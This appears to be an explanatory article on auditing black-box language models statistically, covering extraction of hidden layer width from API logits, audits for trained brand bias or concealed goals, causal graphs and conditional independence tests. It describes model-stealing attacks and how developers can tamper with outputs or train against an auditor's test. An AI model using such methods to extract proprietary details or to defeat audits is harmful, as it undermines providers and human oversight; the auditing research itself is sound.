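# Testing whether black-box model outputs reveal hidden properties

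## What does it mean for outputs to reveal a hidden property?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Companies that sell access to such models usually keep the weights and training data private, so an outsider who wants to know what a model learned from, which model it is, or whether it has a concealed goal must work from its responses. An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read responses, but cannot see the weights, the training data or the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes). A hidden property is a fact about a model, its training data or the author of a text that the auditor wants to infer but cannot observe directly.

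Let Q be the prompt, R the response, W the weights, D the training data and H the hidden property. Models usually generate tokens partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different responses. A black-box auditor is therefore studying a family of probability distributions, P(R | Q = q) under the weights W, one for each possible prompt q. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sets up the auditing problem similarly, as a map from inputs to distributions over outputs. If two models have the same family of distributions, no test based only on responses can tell them apart, even if their internals differ.

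Researchers differ on whether black-box access includes token log-probabilities, which some providers return along with the text. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts log-probabilities as grey-box access, a step towards white-box access, which covers weights and activations. Researchers who attack commercial models tend to call anything that comes through the public interface black-box, including log-probabilities. The difference matters because log-probabilities can reveal far more per query than text does.

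### Three meanings of "detectable"

The claim that outputs reveal H can mean three things. The weakest is that, for at least one prompt, the distribution of the response R differs with and without H. A stronger claim is that some test, perhaps one not yet invented, could detect this difference with a realistic number of queries. The strongest is that a particular detector finds it. A detector that works establishes all three claims, but one that finds nothing refutes only the third, and its failure is easily mistaken for evidence about the model.

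A hidden property H is identifiable if no two systems that differ in H produce the same distribution of responses. A property may change this distribution and still not be identifiable. For example, a concealed goal might alter a model's answers, but another model without the goal might give exactly the same answers for a harmless reason.

### Reordered units and hidden width

A black-box auditor cannot learn some facts about a model, however many prompts they try. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fact, the order of the hidden units in a standard building block of language models. The block takes a list of numbers x and computes V(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where G, U and V are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function that acts on each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the intermediate list σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux is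 a hidden unit. If the rows of G and U and the columns of V are all reordered in the same way, each unit has the same value in a new position and is multiplied by the same column of V as before. The output is therefore the same for every x, at least in exact arithmetic. The reordering changes the model's weights W but none of its response distributions. A block with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and an auditor cannot determine from the outputs which one the developer has.

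The width of the last hidden layer is at the other extreme. Before it picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Let k be the number of units in the last hidden layer and v the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The list of v scores for a prompt q equals A·g(q), where g(q) is the list of k values in the last hidden layer and A is a weight matrix with v rows and k columns. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same k columns, so the lists span at most k dimensions, however many prompts the auditor sends. In the early LLaMA models from Meta, v was 32,000 and k was between 4,096 and 8,192.

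Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this limit to measure models' width. They sent random prompts, stacked the resulting score lists into a matrix and estimated its rank, the number of independent directions among the lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank rose with each new prompt until it levelled off at 2,048, the true width. OpenAI's public interface at the time showed only the few highest log-probabilities, but it let users raise or lower chosen scores, which was enough to reconstruct the full lists. For a dollar or two each, the method gave widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same limit in parallel work and proposed it as a signature that auditors could use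 to recognise a model.

Even this clean case needs assumptions. The rank can never exceed k, but it can fall short. GPT-2 Small has 768 units in its last hidden layer, but the method finds 757, because at ordinary numerical precision the model's activations vary in only 757 directions. A provider could also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small by adding dimensions of random noise, so that it looked 1,024 wide. The scores therefore identify a model's effective width only if the provider has not tampered with them. The paper also proves that an attacker can recover A only up to a transformation, because a different A, with compensating changes in the earlier layers, yields exactly the same scores.

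OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after learning of the attack. The restrictions didn't change the models' widths or how width shapes the scores, but they made width more expensive to infer. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NightVision, an attack that uses only the log-probability of the one token the model emits. It has to sample each prompt repeatedly until a large set of the same tokens has appeared under many prompts. Across 32 open models, its estimates of width were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four. A typical target took about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a notional dollar per million tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, even the largest budget of some 800 billion tokens was too small for the detector to find the right value.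 Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or a better attack might need fewer tokens, so this failure does not show that the task is infeasible.

Other internal details take very few queries to infer. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows how to infer a model's floating-point format, the number system in which it stores its scores, from a single call. Log-probabilities are the scores shifted by one shared constant, so the method searches for a constant that moves all 20 log-probabilities back onto values the format can represent.

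### A small test, with numbers

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer has trained a shopping assistant to favour brand A over an equivalent brand B. The auditor asks the assistant 20 times to recommend one of the two brands, each time in a fresh conversation with the names in random order, and counts the replies that name A. The null hypothesis is the claim the auditor tries to reject, usually that the hidden property leaves no trace in the responses. In this test, it is that each reply names A with probability one half, independently of the others. The auditor decides in advance to reject it if at least 15 replies name A.

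If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of getting 15 or more out of 20 by luck is 0.021. This is the test's false positive rate (or type I error rate), the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the count is 16, the p-value is 0.006. This is not the probability that the assistant is unbiased, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was beforehand.

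Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the truth is from that hypothesis. If the training raised the rate for brand A to 80 percent, the test with 20 replies has a power of 0.80. At 60 percent, the power is only 0.13, so the auditor will most likely miss the change. Using 200 replies and a threshold of 115 raises the power against the 60 percent rate to about 0.79 and keeps the false positive rate near 0.02.

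A count of 12 does not show that the assistant is neutral, since a rate of either 50 or 60 percent would produce about 12. A count of 16 is evidence against an even split, but it does not show the cause, since Brand A may just be more common in D.

The auditor could work out these probabilities by hand because the null hypothesis fixes the distribution of the count. When it does not, the auditor can sometimes use simulation instead. Zhu and colleagues test whether two models were trained from independent random starting points. They make copies of one model by reordering its hidden units. Under their assumptions about training, these copies are exchangeable with the original, meaning that reordering the collection leaves its joint probability unchanged. If the original resembles the second model more closely than any of 99 copies does, the p-value is 1/100. A black-box auditor cannot run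 this test, because it needs the weights of both models, but can still apply the idea of ranking a real case among exchangeable ones.

### Conditional independence

Many audits ask whether a response carries information about H beyond what the prompt already gives away. R and H are conditionally independent given Q, written R ⊥⊥ H | Q, if

P(R = r | Q = q, H = h) = P(R = r | Q = q)

for every r, q and h that can occur together. Once Q is known, R carries no further information about H.

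For example, two colleagues who take the same train tend to be late on the same days, so their arrival times are dependent. But once we know how late the train was, one colleague's arrival time doesn't help us predict the other's, so the arrival times are conditionally independent given the train's delay. If the colleagues also stop for coffee together on some mornings, their arrival times are no longer conditionally independent, because the stop affects when both of them arrive.

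Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, apply this idea to speeches in the German parliament. Q is a speech, R is a language model's summary of it, and H is the speaker's party group or gender. A speech often reveals the speaker's party, and a faithful summary will too, so they test whether the summary contains information about H beyond what is in the speech. They rejected the null hypothesis, R ⊥⊥ H | Q, for both party group and gender in both of the models they tested. Since the speech was the model's only input, the extra information must have come through W. A plausible route is that D contained the speech or others by the same speaker. A causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, makes such routes explicit.

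### What the auditor samples

The speech audit and the brand audit differ in what varies between observations, so their data can support different conclusions.

In the brand audit, the auditor sends many prompts to one model. H is constant across those prompts because the developer either trained the preference in or did not. A constant is independent of everything, so R ⊥⊥ H | Q holds trivially and there is nothing to test. The auditor needs to compare the responses with an outside standard, such as the even split, or with a reference model whose property is known.

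An auditor can also sample many models, so that H varies across them. NightVision does something close to this in its second phase, which estimates depth, the number of layers. Ellis and colleagues timed the responses of known models to long prompts, fitted a line relating response time to depth and width, and used it to estimate the depth of an unknown model. Each model is one observation, and more queries to the target are a poor substitute for more models. For models with at least three billion parameters, extra tokens barely improved the estimates, which stayed about 50 percent off on average. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different line from the rest, so an auditor who tested one without knowing its family would have misestimated its depth.

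When the auditor samples many source texts, as in the speech audit, the model stays fixed and H varies from author to author. Conditional independence is then a nontrivial claim, and the sample size is the number of texts. The findings apply to how this model treats this body of texts and may not hold for another model or parliament.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should treat any audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero, such as the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool selects two groups, minus the gap that the law tolerates. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. The auditor bears the burden of proof if the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and the provider bears it if the null hypothesis is that the tool does not comply. Their test case is New York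 City's Local Law 144, whose rules call for "statistically significant" bias audits of automated hiring tools without naming a null hypothesis. This omission matters because, if the presumption is compliance and the tool does comply, more data will not make the audit significant except by chance, and an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. The same training data or architecture can produce many different models, whereas responses come from the system being audited. An auditor can also keep using the same test when the developer changes the system's internals. They do not claim that this access is always sufficient. For example, responses cannot establish what the developers intended.

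Casper and colleagues think black-box access falls well short of what a rigorous audit needs. Their main argument is that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. Queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test cases without removing the underlying flaw. Internal access provides evidence that responses do not. For example, an auditor might worry that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed replies. They concede that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

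The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also require the auditor to state assumptions about how the evidence came about, and say that the error rates are undefined without them. The cases differ in the kind of claim being tested. Local Law 144 concerns selection rates over a population of applicants, and given a fair sample of that population, it is hard to see what the weights would add. The guarantee that Casper and colleagues find missing covers every possible prompt. The brand audit falls far short of that guarantee, because 200 replies to one question are compatible with an assistant that pushes brand A only on customers who mention a wedding. The number of queries needed to catch behaviour that rare can exceed any limit the auditor sets.

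## What can a causal graph tell an auditor before any test is run?

More queries help only if the responses carry information about H and the auditor can tell which route that information took. A causal graph lets the auditor work out much of this before sending any prompts. Each variable is a node with an arrow to every variable it directly influences, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point.

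### Chains, forks and colliders

In a chain, one variable influences a second, which influences a third. If advertising affects how much people smoke, and smoking leaves tar in the lungs, then advertising and tar are dependent. Among people who smoke the same amount, though, advertising and tar are independent. In a fork, one variable influences two others, as the late train influenced the two colleagues. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path in both cases.

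A collider is a variable on a path with two arrows pointing into it. Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect, opening a path that was closed. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are independent reasons why a car might not start. But if we know that the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

*Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The train's delay does not d-separate two colleagues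 who also stop for coffee together, because the coffee stop is a second fork.

### From the graph to the data

Two assumptions connect the graph to data. The Markov condition says that variables are conditionally independent whenever the graph d-separates them. It can fail if the graph leaves out a common cause. Faithfulness is the converse: the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) sums up faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". An auditor needs the Markov condition to refute a graph by finding a dependence between variables that the graph d-separates. The auditor also needs faithfulness to infer from an independence that one variable does not influence another.

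Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives an example in which X influences Y with strength a, Y influences Z with strength b, and X also influences Z directly with strength c. If the effects are linear, the total effect of X on Z is ab + c, which is zero when c = −ab. Suppose a developer's decision to promote brand A raises a model's preference for it by 2 units, and each unit adds 10 percentage points to the share of replies that name brand A. The same decision also adds an output filter that lowers the share by 20 points, so the share is the same as it would have been without the decision. Holding the preference fixed would reveal the filter's effect, but a black-box auditor cannot observe the preference.

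The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that in the standard Gaussian and multinomial models, the parameter values that cancel exactly have zero volume, so any smooth prior over the parameters gives them probability zero. But an auditor with a finite sample cannot distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation, which is much more common. In the simulations in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), the volume of nearly unfaithful parameter values grew significantly as the graph gained loops (variables joined by more than one path).

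In a system that somebody has tuned, faithfulness can also fail for reasons other than coincidence. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, show how a designer might stop a score from depending on a proxy for ethnicity, such as a name. Suppose the proxy influences another input with strength β, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. If the designer sets the proxy's weight to −β times the other input's weight, the proxy's direct effect on the score exactly cancels its effect through the other input. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a bias test could produce the same cancellation unintentionally, so an auditor has the least reason to assume faithfulness when the developer has trained against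 the auditor's own test.

### The audit graph

The graph for the speech audit takes a few steps to build. The training data shape the weights, so D → W. The model computes its response from the prompt and the weights, so Q → R and W → R. Because it picks tokens partly at random, sampling noise N also influences the response, so N → R. Finally, the author's attribute H influences what the author writes, so H → Q. Together, these arrows give

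H → Q → R ← W ← D, with N → R.

The only path from H to R is the chain through Q, and conditioning on Q blocks it. The graph therefore implies R ⊥⊥ H | Q. A direct calculation gives the same result. Write the response as R = f(Q, W, N). If W and N are independent of the tested texts and their authors, then

P(R = r | Q = q, H = h) = P(f(q, W, N) = r),

and h does not appear on the right. A model fixed independently of the tested texts adds no information about their authors, however large it is.

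This holds even for a prejudiced model. Suppose a model infers from a speaker's phrasing that she is a woman and summarises her speech more harshly for that reason. The inference runs entirely through Q, so R and H are still independent given Q, and even a perfect test would find no dependence. Simnacher and colleagues define bias as information about H beyond what the source text contains, which excludes this kind of prejudice.

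The derivation fails if the developer trained the model on the tested texts or on others by the same authors. H then influences D, which adds the path H → D → W → R. This path bypasses Q, so conditioning on Q leaves it open.

Simnacher and colleagues use a toy model to show that a finished model can pass on information in this way, even though its weights no longer change. Each "text" is a list of ten random numbers, and H is the first number plus noise, so Q predicts H imperfectly. The model stores a set of training pairs and responds to a text with the average H of the k nearest stored texts. On fresh texts, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent rejected the null hypothesis about 5 percent of the time. On the training texts, the dependence was real, and the test detected it more often when k was smaller. Each training text is its own nearest neighbour, so its own H, including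 the noise that Q does not predict, makes up 1/k of the response.

The toy model did not change during either test, but in the second case the tested values had helped determine it. Conditioning on W as well as Q would block the path. Independence fails over repetitions of the whole process, in which new texts appear and the developer trains on them.

### When H is a property of the model

If H is a property of the model, such as a trained preference for brand A, the graph changes. The developer's decision about H shapes the training data, so the graph is now

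H → D → W → R ← Q, with N → R.

Conditioning on Q does not block the chain from H to R, so the responses may well carry information about H. But, as in the brand audit, H never varies within one model. The auditor may have ten thousand draws of Q, N and R but has only one of H, D and W, so more prompts cannot test whether R depends on H.

The auditor therefore needs a theory of what responses would look like without H, such as the even split, or other models for comparison. A single reference model known to lack H may not be enough. If its responses differ from the audited model's, the weights must differ too, but weights differ for many reasons besides H.

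An auditor who has a collection of models labelled as having or lacking H can test for dependence across models, but the collection may contain a fork. For example, if every model with a concealed goal comes from one laboratory, that laboratory influences both H and everything else about W, and the responses may reveal only the laboratory's house style.

### Discarding responses

An auditor can create a dependence by filtering the data. Suppose a model writes a harsh summary with probability one half, regardless of the speech or speaker. The auditor collects summaries of 100 speeches from each of two parties, and 50 are harsh for each party. A reviewer who knows the speakers then looks for summaries that seem wrong, and removes 40 harsh summaries of the first party's speeches as unfair. This leaves 10 harsh summaries out of 60 for the first party and 50 out of 100 for the second. A standard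 test comparing these proportions gives a p-value below 0.001, so an even-handed model appears biased against the second party.

Let S indicate whether a summary stays in the data. The reviewer's decision depends on both the response R and the party H, so R → S ← H, and S is a collider. An auditor who analyses only the remaining summaries conditions on S, which opens the path between R and H, and conditioning on Q does not close it. Hiding the speakers' identities from the reviewer would solve the problem, because S would then depend on H only through the speech and its summary.

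The response is also a collider, because Q, W and N all influence it. Suppose an auditor sends the same 100 prompts, half of them medical, to an audited model and a reference model, and drops all refusals. The reference model answers everything, while the audited model refuses 25 of the medical prompts. Both attach a warning to every medical answer and to no others. Warnings then appear in 50 percent of the reference model's answers and 33 percent of the audited model's remaining answers, so the audited model looks less cautious even though it is more so. The auditor can avoid this by counting a refusal as a response.

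### Randomising prompts

In logs of ordinary use, people choose their own prompts, so a user's traits may influence both the prompt Q and, through a stored profile, the response R. If the auditor assigns prompts at random instead, those traits no longer influence Q. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that intervening on a variable removes all the arrows into it, because the experimenter's choice replaces whatever normally determines its value. No common cause can then link Q to R, so any difference beyond chance between the responses to two prompts must come from the prompts.

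Interventions can also refute a graph. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) describes a graph in which caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once courseload is fixed. If an experimenter holds courseload fixed, raises caffeine intake and sees grades change, the graph is wrong. Similarly, an auditor could change the speaker's name at the top of a speech, keep the text the same and see whether the summaries change.

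Randomisation cannot remove every problematic arrow. A real speech already has an author, so sending speeches in random order leaves H → Q in place. An auditor also cannot randomly assign gender or race, so Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on proxies such as names. Randomising Q does not affect the arrows into W either, so it cannot make a model's own H vary.

### Two lenders with the same data

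Without interventions, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell which graph is right. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves this with two scenarios, which we can read as two lenders. Let H be a borrower's group, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let Y be +1 if the borrower repays and −1 if not, and let R be the lender's score.

For the first lender, the probability of repayment depends on a person's group, H. It is 1/(1 + e^(−2H)), which is 88 percent in one group and 12 percent in the other. The lender sees two inputs. Q₁ equals H and might be something like a great-great-grandfather's profession. Q₂ is a financial record, equal to repayment, Y, plus standard normal noise. The score that best predicts repayment is R = Q₁ + Q₂, which is lower for people in one group than for people in the other with the same financial record.

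The second lender sees only Q₃, which might be income. Group influences income, and the probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−2Q₃)), depends only on income. Within group H, income follows a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One is centred at H + 1 with weight 1/(1 + e^(−2H)), and the other is centred at H − 1 with the remaining weight. The best score is R = Q₃.

Y, H and R have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The first lender's score is H + Y plus noise, so within each group it follows the same mixture as income in the second borrower population. Given R = r and H = h, the first lender's log-odds of repayment are 2h from the group's repayment rate plus 2(r − h) from the financial record, which sum to 2r. This total does not depend on h, so the probability of repayment matches the second lender's.

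Any test based only on Y, H and R must therefore give the same result for both lenders, although the first seems to be profiling borrowers and the second does not. Even with data on the inputs, both causal structures remain possible if Q₃ = Q₁ + Q₂, unless the auditor makes assumptions about what the inputs mean.

Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the two graphs imply different conditional independences, so they can share a distribution only if faithfulness fails. It fails for the first lender because H directly influences Y but the two are independent given R. This cancellation results from choosing the score that best predicts repayment, not from coincidence.

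By choosing the model's inputs, a black-box auditor can learn more than someone who only has records of past decisions. If the auditor can raise Q₁ while holding Q₂ fixed, a change in the score will show that the first lender uses group. The test would not show whether lending according to income is fair.

### Testing graphs with hidden variables

An auditor with data on several variables can test the independences that a proposed graph implies. There can be on the order of 4ⁿ of these for n observed variables. An auditor who observes every variable in the graph needs to test only whether each one is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes, because the other independences follow. But a black-box auditor cannot observe D, W or N, so cannot condition on them.

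Jeong and colleagues identify a smaller set of independences that involves only observed variables and implies all the rest. Their algorithm, ListCI, lists them one at a time. On an expert-drawn graph of 11 signalling molecules in cells, it reduced 76,580 independences to ten. Jeong and colleagues tested the ten on 853 samples, and three failed at the 5 percent level. One failure, with a p-value of 0.036, could easily be a false positive among ten tests, but the other two had p-values of 0.002 and below 0.0005. The graph may therefore need revision, although researchers have used it as the correct answer when benchmarking other methods. ListCI took more than an hour on some graphs with 70 variables.

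A graph that passes every such test may still be wrong. If the auditor observes H, Q and R, the original audit graph implies only R ⊥⊥ H | Q. Reversing the arrow from H to Q gives a graph with the same implication, so no test of independence can distinguish the two graphs. Adding the training path H → D → W → R gives a graph that implies no independence among the three variables, so no data on them could contradict it. A rejection of R ⊥⊥ H | Q is therefore evidence against the original graph, but it does not show that training is the explanation, because a file name that identifies the speaker and reaches the model along with the speech would produce the same dependence.

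Hidden variables can also leave traces that are not conditional independences. In a smoking example that Jeong and colleagues use, smoking leads to tar, and an unobserved cause, perhaps genetic, influences both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose also that advertising influences smoking and tar influences cancer. The only conditional independence this graph implies is between advertising and tar given smoking. But it also implies that

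Σₛ P(cancer | advertising, s, tar) P(s | advertising)

is the same at every level of advertising, where s runs over the levels of smoking. The sum is the cancer rate we would see if someone set the amount of tar directly, in which case advertising would have no route left to cancer. Statisticians call this a Verma constraint. As *Smooth, identifiable supermodels of discrete DAG models with latent variables* (2015) explains, such constraints can distinguish graphs that conditional independences cannot.

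Other constraints are inequalities. Suppose an auditor randomises which brand a prompt names first, and wants to know whether the order affects the assistant's recommendation only through what its written reasoning concludes about price. When brand A comes first, 80 percent of replies call A cheaper and recommend A. When it comes second, 70 percent call A cheaper and recommend B. If order worked only through that conclusion, calling A cheaper would lead to recommending A in at least 80 percent of conversations and to recommending B in at least 70 percent. Those shares can't total more than 100 percent, so order must affect the recommendation in some other way. The constraint violated here is the instrumental inequality, which Pearl discussed in 1995. It applies even if hidden causes affect both the reasoning and the recommendation.

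In *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models*, Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) give a method for deriving the constraints, both equalities and inequalities, that a graph places on observed data. They prove that the method finds all of them if each observed variable has finitely many possible values and no group of variables linked by hidden causes has more than one such cause. The proof does not cover a triangle in which three variables have no arrows between them but each pair shares its own hidden cause. Three models could form roughly this pattern if each pair shared some training data that the third model lacked. In such a triangle, the three variables cannot all equal 1 half the time and all equal 0 the other half, but the method cannot derive this constraint.

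To use the method on free text, an auditor would first have to reduce the responses to a small set of labels. Testing the resulting constraints is also difficult. According to *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026), there is no general framework for Verma constraints that leaves the shape of the distribution largely open. Bhattacharya and Nabi's 2022 tests use a Verma constraint but assume a particular family of distributions, and an auditor will rarely know which family a model's responses belong to.

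## How is conditional independence tested, and what must be assumed?

Testing R ⊥⊥ H | Q is straightforward if Q takes only a few values. If an audit uses two prompts, for example, the auditor tests whether R and H are independent among the replies to each prompt, then combines the results. Each of these tests can be a permutation test, which shuffles the values of H among the replies to that prompt and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger association than the shuffled ones. If R and H are independent within the group, the real pairing is no more likely to show a strong association than any shuffled one, so the test keeps its false positive rate at any sample size.

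In the speech audit, no two observations share a value of Q, so the auditor can't shuffle party labels among observations with the same Q. Shuffling them across different speeches would also break the link between H and Q, and the test would then reject conditional independence just because the parties talk about different things. The auditor has to compare similar speeches instead, which requires an assumption about how smoothly R and H vary with Q.

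### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable when Q is continuous. Suppose the auditor will tolerate a false positive rate of α, such as 5 percent. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which R ⊥⊥ H | Q, then its power is at most α against every distribution in which R and H are conditionally dependent given Q. The auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if R and H are discrete or all the variables are bounded.

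A complicated enough dependence on Q can imitate any dependence between R and H. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Q is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and d is its thirtieth decimal digit. R is d plus standard normal noise, and H is d plus separate standard normal noise. R and H then have a correlation of 0.89, and Q looks irrelevant to both. Yet R ⊥⊥ H | Q, because the exact value of Q determines d, leaving only independent noise.

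Shah and Peters's proof applies the same trick to an arbitrary dependent distribution. They write a rounded copy of H into the far digits of Q, which changes each data point by a tiny amount but makes R and H conditionally independent. A test that usually rejects conditional independence on the original data will usually reject it on the altered data too, where rejection is a false positive. H could be hidden in too many places for any test to check them all, though an auditor who knew which digits to check could often spot the alteration. In fact, some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event.

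An auditor who sees each speech only once faces much the same difficulty, although text is not continuous in the mathematical sense. The exact wording of a speech can serve the same role as the thirtieth digit. A lookup table from wording to speaker would account for any dependence between summary and party in the collection, and the auditor cannot rule out from the data alone that the summaries depend on wording in such an intricate way.

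The imitation need not be so contrived. In a simulation, Shah and Peters drew Q from a standard normal distribution and set both R and H to

exp(−Q²/2) sin(aQ)

plus independent noise. R and H are conditionally independent for every a, but a larger a packs more waves into the curve, so a regression needs more data to trace it. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, their own test rejected too often with 100 observations when a was 6, with 1,000 when a was 12, and with 10,000 when a was 18. More data fixed the problem for a given curve, but there was always a wavier one.

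An auditor therefore has to exclude some conditionally independent distributions in advance, and the tests below differ in which ones they exclude.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters's test assumes that the auditor can predict R and H from Q reasonably well. It needs R and H to be numbers, so let R be a harshness score for a summary and let H be 1 for one party and 0 for the other. Write m_R(q) for the average of R when Q = q, and m_H(q) for the average of H, which in this case is the probability that the speaker belongs to the first party. The auditor estimates both functions by regression, with any method that predicts well, and computes for each speech i

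Mᵢ = (Rᵢ − m̂_R(Qᵢ)) (Hᵢ − m̂_H(Qᵢ)).

Each bracket is a residual, the part of the value that the regression on Q did not predict. Suppose the regressions predict a harshness of 4 for the summary of a speech and a 70 percent chance that its speaker is from the first party. If the harshness is 6 and the speaker is from that party, M is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. M is positive when the summary is harsher than predicted and the speaker is from the first party, or when the summary is milder than predicted and the speaker is not from that party.

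If R ⊥⊥ H | Q and the regressions are exact, the products average zero. The generalised covariance measure is the scaled average

T = √n · mean(M) / sd(M),

where n is the number of speeches and sd is the standard deviation. Under the null hypothesis T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 400 speeches, a mean product of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, T is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.012.

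Real regressions make errors. Let e_R and e_H be the errors in the two estimated averages, and ε and ξ the true residuals. Then

M = (ε + e_R)(ξ + e_H) = εξ + ε·e_H + ξ·e_R + e_R·e_H.

Under the null hypothesis, the first term averages zero, and the middle two terms shrink toward zero as the regressions improve, because each multiplies an error by noise. The last term can have a nonzero average if both regressions make errors on the same speeches, and T multiplies that average by √n. Shah and Peters therefore require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. This holds if each shrinks faster than 1/√n, a fairly slow rate, or if one shrinks more slowly and the other shrinks fast enough to compensate.

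An auditor who adds data without reducing the regression errors becomes more likely to wrongly flag a model. Suppose ε and ξ both have a standard deviation of 1, and both regressions miss by 0.1, always in the same direction as each other. The last term then averages 0.01. With 1,000 speeches, this shifts T by about 0.3 and raises the false positive rate from 5 to 6 percent. With 10,000 speeches, the shift is 1 and the rate is 17 percent. With 40,000, the rate is 52 percent.

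He and colleagues argue that such errors, more than adversarial constructions, explain why conditional independence tests fail in practice. They study the kernel-based conditional independence test, which checks many functions of R, H and Q at once. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of this test. They show that if the auditor knew the true conditional averages of those functions, a simple test would keep its intended false positive rate at every sample size and would detect any dependence given enough data. All the difficulty that the theorem describes therefore comes from having to estimate those averages by regression. The auditor must also choose how to weight different regions of Q. They found that a well-chosen weighting can greatly improve power, but that choosing it from the data can increase false positives.

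### Dependence with no covariance

The generalised covariance measure detects only dependence that leaves an average covariance between the residuals. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) give an example that it misses in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*. Suppose H is a speaker's position on a left–right scale, with a standard normal distribution that does not depend on Q, and the harshness of the summary, R, is H² plus noise. H strongly affects R, but summaries are as harsh for speakers on the far left as for those on the far right, and gentler for those in the centre. The covariance is therefore zero, and more data will not help the test detect the effect.

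Covariances can also cancel across prompts. If a model is harsher to one party on immigration and harsher to the other by the same amount on tax, the average covariance over all speeches may be zero. Weighting the products differently for different values of Q can detect this pattern, but not the first one, where the covariance is zero at every Q.

Shah and Peters show that testing whether the residuals are independent, a stronger condition than zero covariance, can lead to rejecting a true null hypothesis of conditional independence. Let R be Q times one noise variable and H be Q times another. R and H are conditionally independent given Q, but both residuals tend to be large when Q is far from zero. Their sizes are therefore correlated, so a good test of independence will reject the null hypothesis.

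Lundborg and colleagues' projected covariance measure instead asks whether H helps to predict the average response. Its null hypothesis is

E(R | H, Q) = E(R | Q),

where E denotes an average. The auditor splits the data in half. On the first half, the auditor trains a model to predict R from H and Q together, then removes whatever Q alone can predict. What is left is a function s(H, Q) that estimates how H shifts the expected response. On the second half, the auditor computes the generalised covariance measure with s(H, Q) in place of H, and rejects at the 5 percent level if T is above 1.645. (The full method also gives less weight to observations where R is noisy.) In the example with two extremes, s would come out close to H², which does covary with R. The split matters because s will partly fit noise in the data that produced it, and testing on the same data would count that noise as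 dependence.

Because the split is random, two auditors with the same data could reach different conclusions. Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits, which made the test somewhat conservative in their simulations. In one simulation, R and H both followed the same wave in Q and were otherwise unrelated. The kernel-based test rejected far too often, while the projected covariance measure with a single split rejected close to 5 percent of the time in the larger samples. When the simulated dependence involved complicated interactions, only the projected covariance measure had good power throughout among the methods they tried.

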